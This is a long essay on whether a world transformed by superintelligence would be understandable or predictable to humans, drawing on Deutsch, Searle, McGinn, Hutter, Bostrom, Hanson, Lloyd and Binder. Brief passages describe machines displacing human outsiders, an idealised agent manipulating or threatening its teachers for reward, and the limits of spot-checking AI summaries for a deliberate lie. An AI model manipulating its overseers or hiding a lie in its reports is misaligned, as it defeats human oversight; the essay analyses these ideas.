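The first three steps are very secure. The fourth is an assumption about physics, but anyone who expects ordinary computers to become superintelligent has little reason to reject it. In *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan (1998) wrote that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He found it slightly incoherent to use Turing's results to argue that machines can think and then to suppose that thinking machines would do something no Turing machine can.

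The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same results against the comparison with animals. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) he wrote that he had real trouble with the notion that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. Turing machines can solve problems that finite automata cannot, because finite automata have a fixed number of internal states and no additional memory. A turnstile of this kind could record whether an odd or even number of people had passed, but it could not tell whether as many had left as had entered, because a large enough crowd would exceed the number its states could represent. A Turing machine could, since it always has more tape. Nobody has found a realistic machine that surpasses the Turing machine in the same way. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed and memory.

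If minds are like this, the step from dogs to people may have been from limited to general thinking, with no further step of that kind.

The physicist David Deutsch developed the idea most fully in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He noticed that many systems become universal in a sudden jump. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits can express any whole number when a digit's value depends on its position. A script with one picture per word needs a new picture for each new word, whereas an alphabet can already spell words that nobody has coined yet. Deutsch argued that humans made a similar jump in their ability to explain things. In his view, a creature that can invent and criticize explanations can do so on any subject, so people are "universal explainers". Other thinkers may have more speed and memory, but people can increase their own by building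 machines.

Deutsch also argued against any permanent limit on human understanding. If part of reality were beyond people's understanding, however much help they had, it would presumably affect the part they can understand, and then they couldn't fully explain that part either. He thought that believing in such a limit was therefore no better than believing in gods who meddle with the world. This seems too strong, because an effect that people can't explain can still have a cause that somebody else understands. Many things that happen to a dog, such as being taken to the vet every spring, have causes it can't understand, but those causes aren't supernatural.

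If universality is true, people could have anything explained to them, though they might still be unable to predict it in time or imagine it from the inside. Whether they could also judge the future as good or bad depends on one's view of ethics. Deutsch thought that moral questions have true answers which people can discover by argument, so in his view a superintelligence could explain its ethics as well as its physics. If values instead come from upbringing or taste, a person could follow the explanation and still not know whether to welcome that future.

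### Following the steps without understanding them

The weak point of the Turing-machine argument is the move from the fifth step to the sixth, because a person may carry out every step of a process without understanding it.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with an enormous rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules to copy out other shapes, and passes back good answers. Searle concluded that computers do not understand what they process. Many philosophers replied that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese, but they agreed with Searle that the man, as described, does not. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's thoughts by hand would be in the man's position, so the fact that people can carry out any computation, given enough time and paper,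 doesn't by itself show that they would understand those thoughts.

Suppose a trainer taught a chimpanzee to follow a simple table of rules and gave it endless time and paper. The chimpanzee could then simulate a human physicist, but nobody would conclude that it understood physics.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complex Novelty*, explicitly disagreed with Egan. He wrote that some insights are out of reach for any brain that lacks the necessary size and design, that human brains are not the maximum, and that there is probably no maximum. He did not try to prove this in the post, but his main example, the Rubik's Cube, shows well what an insight adds to a list of steps.

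As a child, Yudkowsky found a Rubik's Cube among some toys and tried for months to solve it. He finally learned from a library book that it was unsolvable, because someone had taken it apart and reassembled it in a position that can't be reached by turning a solved cube. One way to prove this is to list every position that can be reached, about 43 quintillion, and check that this one is missing. At one position per second, that would take about a hundred times the age of the universe.

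The other way is to notice a pattern. Each quarter turn moves four corner pieces around in a ring and four edge pieces around in another. Moving four pieces around in a ring amounts to three swaps, so each turn makes six. Since six is even, no series of turns can add up to an odd number of swaps. If a cube is perfect except that two pieces have changed places, somebody has taken it apart. A person who had gone through the whole list would also know that this cube was impossible, but a person who sees the pattern knows why and can use the same idea on other puzzles. Turing's theorem guarantees that a person could go through the list, but not that they could see the pattern.

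Yudkowsky was willing to bet that nobody could get a chimpanzee to understand this idea. But the bet does not refute Egan, who expected us to work on what aliens told us until it made sense, not to simulate them by hand. He presented this as a suspicion that "something broadly similar" to the computing result applies to minds. Evidence about teaching and learning bears on that conjecture more directly than any theorem does.

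One reader of the interview objected that by the same reasoning earthworms should be able to understand people, since they too have neurons. This fails because universality depends on how the parts work together, and nobody can get an earthworm to follow a new set of rules. Another reader, Harald Striepe, raised the more serious problem of working memory. To understand a complicated relationship, a person has to hold enough of it in mind at once. A notebook can store any number of facts, but it doesn't increase how many its owner can think about together.

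People can partly overcome the limits of working memory by treating a group of things as one. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in place, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Masters see familiar groups of pieces as single things, so they can remember more of a real position without having a bigger working memory. Good concepts help everyone else in the same way. The concept of inflation, for example, lets a person think about millions of prices at once. Nobody knows whether every important idea can be broken into parts small enough for a person to hold in mind. If an idea had a thousand parts, each of which mattered to all the others, there might be no concept that made it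 simple enough to understand.

A more general objection is that universality looks like a coincidence. It would be odd if the highest kind of understanding needed exactly as much intelligence as inventing farming did. The reply is that the ability to explain things may be what made farming and science possible. The first species to cross the threshold would then be the first to discuss it, and would probably be only just above it. This removes the coincidence, but a species that had barely qualified would have minds that were general but slow and forgetful, and some of its members might not qualify on every subject. Most people never learn quantum field theory, and it isn't obvious that all of them could, even with a thousand years of teaching.

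*Complex Novelty* also gives a mathematical reason to think that insights never run out. The busy beaver problem is to find the most steps that any halting Turing machine with a given number of internal states can take when started on a blank tape. For one to four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. No single program can work out the whole series, which suggests that larger machines keep showing new kinds of behavior. But this limit applies to every computer, including a superintelligent one. Yudkowsky also thought that someone with unlimited time would eventually come across the longest-running machine of each size. So the example suggests that there will always be more to learn, but it does not show that any of it is beyond human understanding.

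### Ideas that human minds might be unable to form

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the idea of cognitive closure in a 1989 paper on consciousness. He called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and a person may grasp some that a monkey cannot. The property itself need not be strange, since electrons were just as real before any animal could think about them.

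McGinn argued that humans cannot understand the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People can observe their experiences by looking inward, but they don't observe the brain that way, and when they examine a brain they find an object in space with no sign of experience. They can infer hidden properties to explain what they see, but he thought that explaining a spatial object only ever requires more properties of the same sort. He concluded that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans will never find.

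The step about inference is doubtful. Physicists have used mathematics to form ideas, such as a particle with no definite position, that resemble nothing they have ever seen. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that the animals in these comparisons do not understand the questions either. Monkeys, for example, are not puzzled by electrons. People can say what puzzles them about consciousness and can often recognize a bad answer, which suggests that their position is different from the animals', though it doesn't prove that they will find a good answer.

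Cognitive closure would make some truths incomprehensible because nobody could explain them to us, however much time or paper we had. But it would make the future as a whole incomprehensible only if it were widespread or affected something people depend on. If McGinn is right, people have always been unable to understand a fact about their own consciousness, the thing they know best, yet they still understand ordinary things such as what a hospital is for.

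### Too much to read

Even if Egan and Deutsch are right that nothing is beyond human understanding, people might not have enough time to understand a much greater mind. Aaronson thought that a mind like ours running ten thousand times faster would be impressive, but that people could still understand its history by "playing it in extreme slow motion". Replaying one day of its thought at our speed would take about 27 years.

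The slowdown could also be far worse. Computer scientists distinguish tasks that get steadily harder as they grow from tasks that roughly double in difficulty with each small addition. As far as anyone knows, simulating a quantum computer by hand is the second kind. The direct method for a machine with just 50 quantum bits requires keeping track of 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about a million billion. Writing them down once, at one per second, would take about 36 million years, and 51 bits would take twice as long. A universal machine can finish eventually, but with this method Egan's notebook would need room for all those numbers.

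Reading speed already sets a much tighter limit, even for text in plain English. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words daily, or about 2.6 billion in 60 years without a day off. A million AIs each writing 100 words a second would produce that much in about 26 seconds.

Hanson's answer to this sort of problem was that individuals have limits on the complexity they can handle but humanity as a whole does not, because groups already understand and manage things that no member could. The numbers support him up to a point. To read everything that the million AIs wrote, humanity would need about 72 million full-time readers, or roughly one worker in fifty, which would be expensive but possible. With a billion AIs, it would need 72 billion readers, several times the number of people alive. Even the 72 million would have trouble combining what they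 had read, since they would have no time left to talk.

Detailed understanding might also come too late to be useful. Sullivan compared people to an old computer chip used to break codes that a much newer chip changes every day. The old chip would break each code eventually, but only after the code had changed.

Nobody reads everything that people write now, but few would call the present incomprehensible for that reason. People rely on summaries, which are enough when most of the detail makes no difference to what the reader wants to know. For example, a driver needs to know only the air pressure in a car tire, even though the tire contains more than a billion trillion molecules of air.

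A short account can also be enough when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture at which he reportedly said nothing. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. Mathematicians already knew that the number wasn't prime, but nobody had found its factors. Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding them, but his audience needed only a few minutes to see that he was right. A superintelligence could present many of its discoveries this way, and people could check them without following how it made them.

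Some mathematical results seem to have no short explanation. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers of the same color fit Pythagoras's formula a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which would take roughly 13,000 lifetimes to read. Anyone can understand the question, and the researchers could explain their method, which was to split the problem into about a million cases and have a program deal with each. But the only known reason the coloring becomes impossible at 7,825 is that every case fails, and there may be no better one.

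Summaries also have to be honest, which readers can test by comparing random passages with the full record. If one passage in a hundred misrepresents the record, readers who check 300 passages have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misrepresentation. If there is one crucial lie among a million passages, their chance of finding it is about three in ten thousand. Spot checks are therefore good for detecting general carelessness but not a single deliberate lie. Readers can improve their odds if they know where a lie would matter most, or if they can pay a rival to look for it.

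Much the same applies to judging whether a future is good. A summary of a company merger might be accurate in every sentence but leave out what happens to the pensions. To judge a world they knew only through summaries, people would have to trust the writers to know what their readers cared about.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Predicting the future is a separate question from understanding it, because people can sometimes predict what they can't explain. Sullivan distinguished failing to predict the future from being unable to imagine it. People in 1798 couldn't have predicted 1898, and people in 1898 were no better at predicting 1998. Sullivan thought Vinge was worried instead that people might be unable even to imagine the possibilities. Sullivan expected that they could imagine a great many, and that one of them might well come close to the truth, although nobody would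 know beforehand which one.

Someone can also predict a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move could only guess the move that seemed best, so the guesses would be the same for both. Believing that Kasparov is the better player wouldn't change those guesses, but it would lead the weak player to predict that Kasparov will win.

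The prediction can be quite precise in chess, where Elo ratings convert a difference in strength into an expected score. A reader of the interview with Egan mentioned two chess programs that ran on the same hardware and were about 400 points apart. With that gap, the stronger program should score about 91 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Someone who knew only the ratings could confidently predict the winner of a long match without knowing what any of the moves would be or what they were for.

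One reader of a later reposting, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, objected that there is nothing special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps to it. We can predict that a thousand coin tosses will come out about half heads without being able to predict any single toss, and coins aren't intelligent. But the prediction about coins follows from the odds on each toss. If a weak player wrote down odds for each move in Kasparov's game and played it out from them, the result would be a mediocre game, and the player might well predict that Kasparov would lose. A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* argued that the odds at each bounce in a pinball machine are enough to show that the ball will reach the bottom, but that predicting Kasparov's result also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

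This kind of prediction requires knowing what a greater mind wants, and it covers only what that mind is trying to bring about. A spectator who is sure that Kasparov will win cannot say whether his bishop will survive. If people's homes and jobs were like the bishop, people would know that the superintelligence was going to succeed but not what was going to happen to them. Also, everybody can recognize checkmate in chess, while a goal such as making people healthy could be met in many very different ways.

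Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Unpredictability of AI* that people cannot predict all the actions of a more intelligent system, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could always predict what a superintelligence would decide, that person could make all the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This is impossible because a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.

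The argument shows only that people would predict some of a superintelligence's decisions wrongly, since the opposite of "always" is "not always". Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is easy to learn, and a person who has learned it can predict that a superintelligence will block a row of two. The argument doesn't establish how many decisions people would get wrong, or whether those would be important. It also applies only to people without help. Someone who could run a copy of the superintelligence faster than the original could read off its decisions in advance without being clever.

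The same proof also applies to differences in ability between humans. It shows that a weak chess player cannot predict all of Kasparov's moves, since a player who could would be as good as Kasparov. Weaker players can still understand the game, however. Kasparov has published volumes of commentary on his games, and players who could not have found his moves can learn from it why he made them.

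## What physics and economics predict about a world remade by machines

Independent AIs that remade the physical world would still have to obey the laws of physics, and if there were many of them, they would probably compete for energy and materials. Several writers have used these constraints to predict what such a world would be like. Some of their models give precise figures for speed, heat or growth, but none covers everything that people living in that world would want to know.

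### Growing inward and growing outward

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* describes how a singularity would look to ordinary people who took no part in it, whom he calls outsiders. He calls the software minds insiders. He assumes that the insiders design better computers and that robots in factories build them. Outsiders therefore soon become too slow to contribute and can only watch, and what they see depends on the direction in which the machines grow.

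Inward growth packs more computing into a fixed amount of matter until the matter becomes "computronium", the best computer that physics allows. The insiders' affairs become too fast for outsiders to follow live. Outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind, until their recording equipment was also too slow. The insiders might slow down to talk, but a human brain can take in only so much, and Hutter expected intelligent conversation to end after a brief period. From outside, the machines' society might then look like a physical phenomenon, much like a black hole watched from a safe distance.

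In outward growth, the computers take over more and more matter without becoming more efficient. Outsiders soon have to compete with them for resources, and probably lose. The outsiders could flee, but in theory the machines could expand at close to the speed of light, too fast for anyone to outrun. Hutter thought this expansion would end the outsiders' existence or make them part of the machine world.

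Outward growth is more dangerous than inward growth but easier to understand, because a farmer can see computers filling up his valley. Inward growth takes no more land and hides what the machines are doing. Computing currently grows in both ways, as chips get denser and companies build more data centers. Hutter expected outside constraints to determine which would be faster.

He supported his claim about incomprehensibility with an argument from information theory. Compression removes patterns. For example, a program can replace a million zeros with an instruction to write them. Once a program has removed every pattern, the remaining data looks like random noise. Machines would have good reasons to compress their data, since this saves memory and brings out regularities. The more advanced their society became, the more its messages might look like static to everyone else.

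The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to the machines' internal traffic. Browsers already encrypt most web traffic, which makes it look random to anyone who taps the cable. Someone who can't read any of the messages between two banks can still know what a bank is for, what it charges and whether a payment has arrived. Machines that affected people's lives would also have to act outside their own computers, and those actions could not be random, since a bridge built with its steel beams in random positions, for example, would fall down.

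Data that looks like noise is unreadable only without the program that unpacks it. The theorem doesn't settle whether the machines would share that program, or whether people could understand the output. Real systems also rarely compress everything fully, because one wrong bit in a perfectly compressed message can ruin everything after it. Engineers therefore add back some repetition so that computers can correct errors.

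Hutter also compared a very productive machine society to a library of every possible book. Such a library holds no information, because finding the right book takes as much work as writing it. The library seems a poor model of a society that trades and builds things, since members of that society have to choose what to make.

Private communication between machines would make the human world opaque mainly where people needed reasons as well as results. A patient can tell whether a drug has worked without knowing how a machine discovered it. A prisoner denied parole by a machine also knows the result, but may be unable to contest it without the reasons. This is again the problem of opaque institutions, and people could create it by handing such decisions to machines even if the machines did not compress their messages.

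### Bostrom's predictable end states

In 1998, Bostrom questioned whether the future after a singularity would be unpredictable and gave examples of things people could foresee. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, spreading through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The usual reason for expecting this is that matter and energy are useful for almost any very large project. Vinge had suggested that people see no aliens because advanced civilizations are too weird to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, and a wave of colonization would be easy to notice however strange the colonists' thoughts were.

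Bostrom also expected economics to apply if there were many independent competing agents. A machine that kept selling computing time for less than the cost of electricity would run out of money, whatever it was thinking. Hutter reached a similar conclusion from evolution. Whatever goals the first AIs have, those that want resources will tend to acquire more and make more copies of themselves. Eventually the society will consist mostly of such AIs, which will be hostile to one another only when it benefits them.

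Hutter suggested that mathematicians could study the end point of this competition now. He thought competition might push machines toward AIXI, an ideal agent he had defined exactly, which makes the best possible decisions in every environment it might face. He reasoned informally that AIXI, though far above the human level, would probably copy itself if copies served its goals, and would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. But no computer can run AIXI, and real machines that only approximate it might behave differently.

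Bostrom's most ambitious idea was the track hypothesis. If a superintelligence shared its creators' values and could make the world fit them, people could predict the future by asking what the most influential people will value around the time someone creates the first superintelligence. Each plausible value has its own end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Bostrom suggested that once events were on track toward one of these end states, they would continue until they reached it. A person today might therefore be able to write a fairly short list of possible futures.

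The list is short only if the candidate values are known and few. If the creators made a serious mistake, the superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of values nobody would have thought to list. Small differences in values could also lead to very different end states. Suppose two builders both want as much happiness as possible. One counts any pleasant feeling, so that builder's machine fills space with the smallest circuits that can feel pleased. The other counts only happy human lives, so the second machine builds towns. They might have talked for years without noticing that they disagreed. If several powerful groups had to bargain, they might reach a compromise that was on nobody's list.

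Of Bostrom's two methods, economics helps when many agents compete, and the track hypothesis helps when one set of values has won. Bostrom suspected that there might not be multiple competing agents. If there is only one, and nobody knows what it values, neither method helps much. People could still predict that the superintelligence would expand, unless its goal had a natural stopping point. They might know, for example, that it would take apart the asteroids, but not what it would make from them.

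### A forecast of one machine world

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tried to describe a single machine world in far more detail. The book is about "ems" (brain emulations), uploads that people can copy and run at different speeds. Hanson assumed that ems become cheap, then applied standard results from physics, economics and other sciences to see what would follow. When he needed a number, he chose the most likely or simplest value. He usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation.

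Much of the forecast follows from the ability to copy workers. If a company can copy its best programmer a thousand times, no other programmer can charge much more than it costs to run a copy, so wages fall to near the price of renting the hardware. Copies of the thousand or so most productive people earn most of the wages, and most ems are temporary copies that do a short task and then end. The world economy doubles every few weeks, because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce machines.

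The physical forecasts are just as specific. Most ems live in a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. The typical em runs at a thousand times human speed and, if it has a body, is about a millimeter tall. Two such ems have to be within 15 kilometers to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay, which is one reason for the dense cities. Travel seems so slow to them that hardly anyone goes into space. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins, and their lives don't change much.

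Ems' habits would look bizarre, but Hanson gives understandable reasons for them. Scott Alexander explained one such habit, a cheap form of retirement, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Suppose running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year and a retired em has saved only $10. At a thousandth of normal speed, it needs just 10 cents a year, which $10 earns at 1 percent interest. It can therefore retire forever, though it will experience only about a week every twenty years.

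Hanson expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and to at least 10 percent without that condition.

Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, thought even this was too optimistic. On Econlib (2016), he argued that everything depends on whose brains people copy, and that no standard theory answers that question. He expected people to copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves, which he said would make at least 90 percent of the book's details wrong. Hanson allows for slavery in the book but argues that it would bring little profit, because free ems would already work for almost nothing. This answers the point about profit but doesn't show that the people best suited to being copied would be the brilliant, sociable workers he describes. In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan wrote that Hanson lacked the extraordinary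 evidence needed to claim that the economy would double every month.

Alexander liked the book but called it dangerous to assume, as Hanson often does, that stronger competition will lead ems to adopt the best institutions. Hanson includes among these prediction markets (where people bet on future events), which he had promoted for decades with mixed success. Competition removes some bad practices, but many survive because changing them requires everyone to agree at once. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson said that Alexander accepted nearly all the claims within the book's main focus and disagreed mostly about side issues, such as how likely the scenario was.

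That likelihood has fallen since 2016. The book assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but nobody had emulated a human brain. Hanson mentioned in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that some people already expected this and thought ems would be too slow and inefficient to matter beside superintelligence.

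The book is still useful as a test of whether anyone can describe a radically different world. Alexander compared it with *Accelerando*, in which Stross left Economics 2.0 mostly unexplained. Hanson explained how his future society would work, down to its swear words. But he had an easier task, because ems are human minds and scientists already know a good deal about them. He assumed that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) called the book too conservative for later eras in which stranger minds may dominate.

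Hanson's forecast also covers only a short period for ordinary people. He expected the age of em to last a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. In an interview in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said the economy would then change again into something new, "I know not what".

This short period may also explain why Hanson and Bostrom seem to disagree about space. A civilization in a hurry has good reason to stay home at first, even if its successors eventually spread across the galaxy.

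### Limits that bind any machine

Hanson's forecast depends on assumptions about markets and laws, but some physical limits apply to every machine, regardless of its goals or owner. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated these limits for a one-kilogram, one-liter computer he called the "ultimate laptop".

Its speed depends on its energy. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to a completely distinguishable one, where ħ is a constant of nature equal to about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If all the mass of the laptop counts as energy, Einstein's formula E = mc² gives about 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. The limit is then:

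2 × (9.0 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor gets less energy and runs more slowly.

No one is likely to build such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require a laptop the size of a milk carton to give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun does.

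Lloyd also considered a cooler design that stores about one bit per atom in ordinary matter and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. By one common estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Even if each of these took ten thousand of Lloyd's simpler operations, a kilogram of matter could do the work of 10²¹ brains. The ultimate limits rule out infinite progress but leave enormous room for inward growth. However, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that gains from better software, better chip designs and more chip factories will each level off, and that progress could slow long before it reaches the ultimate limits.

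Lloyd's figures support Hutter's point that outsiders would eventually be unable to keep records. Reading 10²³ bits at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years, and by then the contents would have changed. The ultimate laptop would also look like just very hot matter to an outside observer, even though its internal state was perfectly orderly.

A machine civilization could hide what it was thinking more easily than how much energy it was using, because outsiders could measure its heat. Every time a computer erases a bit at room temperature, it must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Engineers can in principle avoid most erasing by making every step reversible, but computers make errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits.

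The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. A signal needs at least 0.04 seconds to travel the Earth's diameter, which would feel like about 12 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a person. A planet-sized mind at that speed would be more like a group of people writing letters to one another than like one person. So people can predict that very fast minds will be either small or loosely connected, without knowing anything about what they think.

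The speed of light also prevents exponential growth from continuing forever. Suppose a machine economy already used all of Earth's mass and its need for matter kept doubling every year. About 54 years later, it would need as much matter as all the stars in the Milky Way contain. But light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the machines could not have reached most of those stars. Beyond a certain size, the economy could grow no faster than the volume of a sphere whose radius expands at the speed of light.

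Computational complexity limits what even a perfect computer can work out. Suppose a lock has a row of on-off switches, and the only way to find the one setting that opens it is to try every setting in turn. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings. If the ultimate laptop could test one setting per operation, it could open a lock with 193 switches within a year. A computer with the mass of the Earth could open one with 275. Quantum search methods could at best roughly double these numbers. Many real problems have shortcuts, so this example doesn't show which tasks a superintelligence couldn't do. But computer scientists have proved that some problems have no fast solution on any ordinary computer. Superintelligent machines would sometimes have to guess, approximate or run experiments, as people do.

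### Friction and self-expanding industry

Ultimate limits determine where growth must stop, but most people affected by it would care more about how fast it happened. More argued that the pace would be slow because a superintelligence would depend on slower people and firms, and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought that one superintelligence, or even a few, would not speed up the economy much, and he expected the effects to be gradual even if superintelligence appeared suddenly.

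In the same exchange, Hanson argued that smarter or faster thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production once. This raises output once, but doesn't automatically make it grow faster from then on.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if AI could do all human work and control robots, factories could produce their own workforce and owners could reinvest most of the output. Today the American economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them. The article is a shorter version of an argument Binder made in a series of posts beginning with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*.

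The calculation uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. A simple case shows the idea. Imagine an economy that makes only one product, a machine that copies itself. If each machine adds 0.6 new machines per year, after replacing worn-out parts, and the new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The full model does this for about 400 industries at once:

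x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

Here x is the output of every industry. A·x is the part industries use up as materials, D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and g·K·x is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. The fastest possible growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries makes both sides equal.

Binder then added the cost of robots and data centers, delays in construction, and poorer ores. Robots are a minor cost, because a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor day and night pays for itself in about six weeks. The table gives the resulting doubling times, which assume full automation but otherwise present technology.

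| Assumption | Factories at emergency production levels | Factories running 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Owners reinvest all output | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People consume a substantial share | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder noted that other estimates assuming full automation, including a 2025 one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, had reached similar results. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by choosing production methods that suit cheap robot labor. This is still several times longer than Hanson's figure of a few weeks.

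Binder and More disagree less than they seem to, because More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics, and Binder starts from full automation by robots. Binder also found substantial early limits on growth. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so total output would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two.

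Part 3 also shows why delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new equipment takes τ years to start working, the growth rate satisfies g = a·e^(−gτ), where a is the rate without any delay. With no delay, increasing a from 1 to 2 cuts the doubling time from about 8 months to 4. With a two-year delay, the same increase cuts it only from about 20 months to 14. This supports part of More's argument, because construction delays, such as waiting for concrete to set, limit how much better machines can speed up growth.

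One reader of Part 1 thought that chip factories would be the bottleneck because they are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so building more factories could offset the longer waits, but admitted not having studied chips in detail. The reply is weaker for the first few doublings, when the world must rely on its existing chip factories. Similarly, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, a shortage of precision gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

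Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. If people remain in control and want only so many things, growth should slow once they have them. Others answered that rival governments could spend without limit on an arms race, and that rulers might want to remake the world to fit an ideology. These are possible reasons for endless growth, but they are much more specific than the claim that an automated economy would naturally grow at full speed. Binder estimated that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than 10 times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings.

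Binder expected regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbors. This is a judgment about politics, and input-output tables provide no evidence for it. A comment on a Forethought podcast with Binder made the broader point that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

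If it did happen, its early stages might be alarming, but they would be easy to understand. The fastest-growing economy would mostly produce machinery, metals, energy and factories, in ways engineers already know. Part 3 finds that a robot economy could grow faster by making some heavy industrial goods with methods from 1947, which used more labor and less equipment.

The model becomes unreliable after a few doublings, as Binder acknowledged. At full speed, those doublings take only a few years. By then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would have invented new technology, so the assumption of fixed methods would no longer hold.

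Physics still allows some predictions about what comes next. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If energy use doubled six times, that heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. After about 13 doublings, it would match the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) similarly argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the final bottleneck of the coming decades will be thermodynamics, not data or money.

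Land would run short at about the same time as the heat became serious. Buildings, roads and other built-up areas cover roughly 1 percent of the world's land, so seven doublings at the same density would cover all of it. An economy that doubled every year would therefore have less than a decade before it had to slow down, move into the oceans or space, or grow inward by getting more out of the matter it already had. Inward growth would leave people more room to live but make the machines harder to understand. The tables can't show which would happen, because that depends on the goals of the machines or their owners.

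## What earlier transformations and old forecasts show

Binder's automated economy would double about once a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards, but so is today's economy. By Hanson's estimates, world output doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years once farming dominated, and every 15 years in the industrial era. If a large change in technology were enough to make the world incomprehensible, farming and industry should already have done so.

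### Growth from foraging to industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. A few separate "growth modes" fit the estimates well. Within each mode, the doubling time stayed the same and output grew by a factor of a few hundred before a much faster mode took over.

The doubling time fell by a factor of about 280 when farming replaced foraging, and by a factor of 60 when industry replaced farming. Another drop of the first size would bring it to about three weeks, and one of the second size to about three months. Growth by a factor of 256 takes eight doublings, or 120 years at the industrial rate, so the pattern suggests another change of mode within decades. Two years earlier, in the message *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) predicted the change within about 50 years and expected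 a new doubling time between one month and four years.

The paper leaves it unclear how much confidence this deserves, and there have been only two transitions to compare. Its abstract says that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. A passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* makes the stronger claim that the conclusion is hard to escape if one takes the model seriously and expects the next transition to resemble the old ones.

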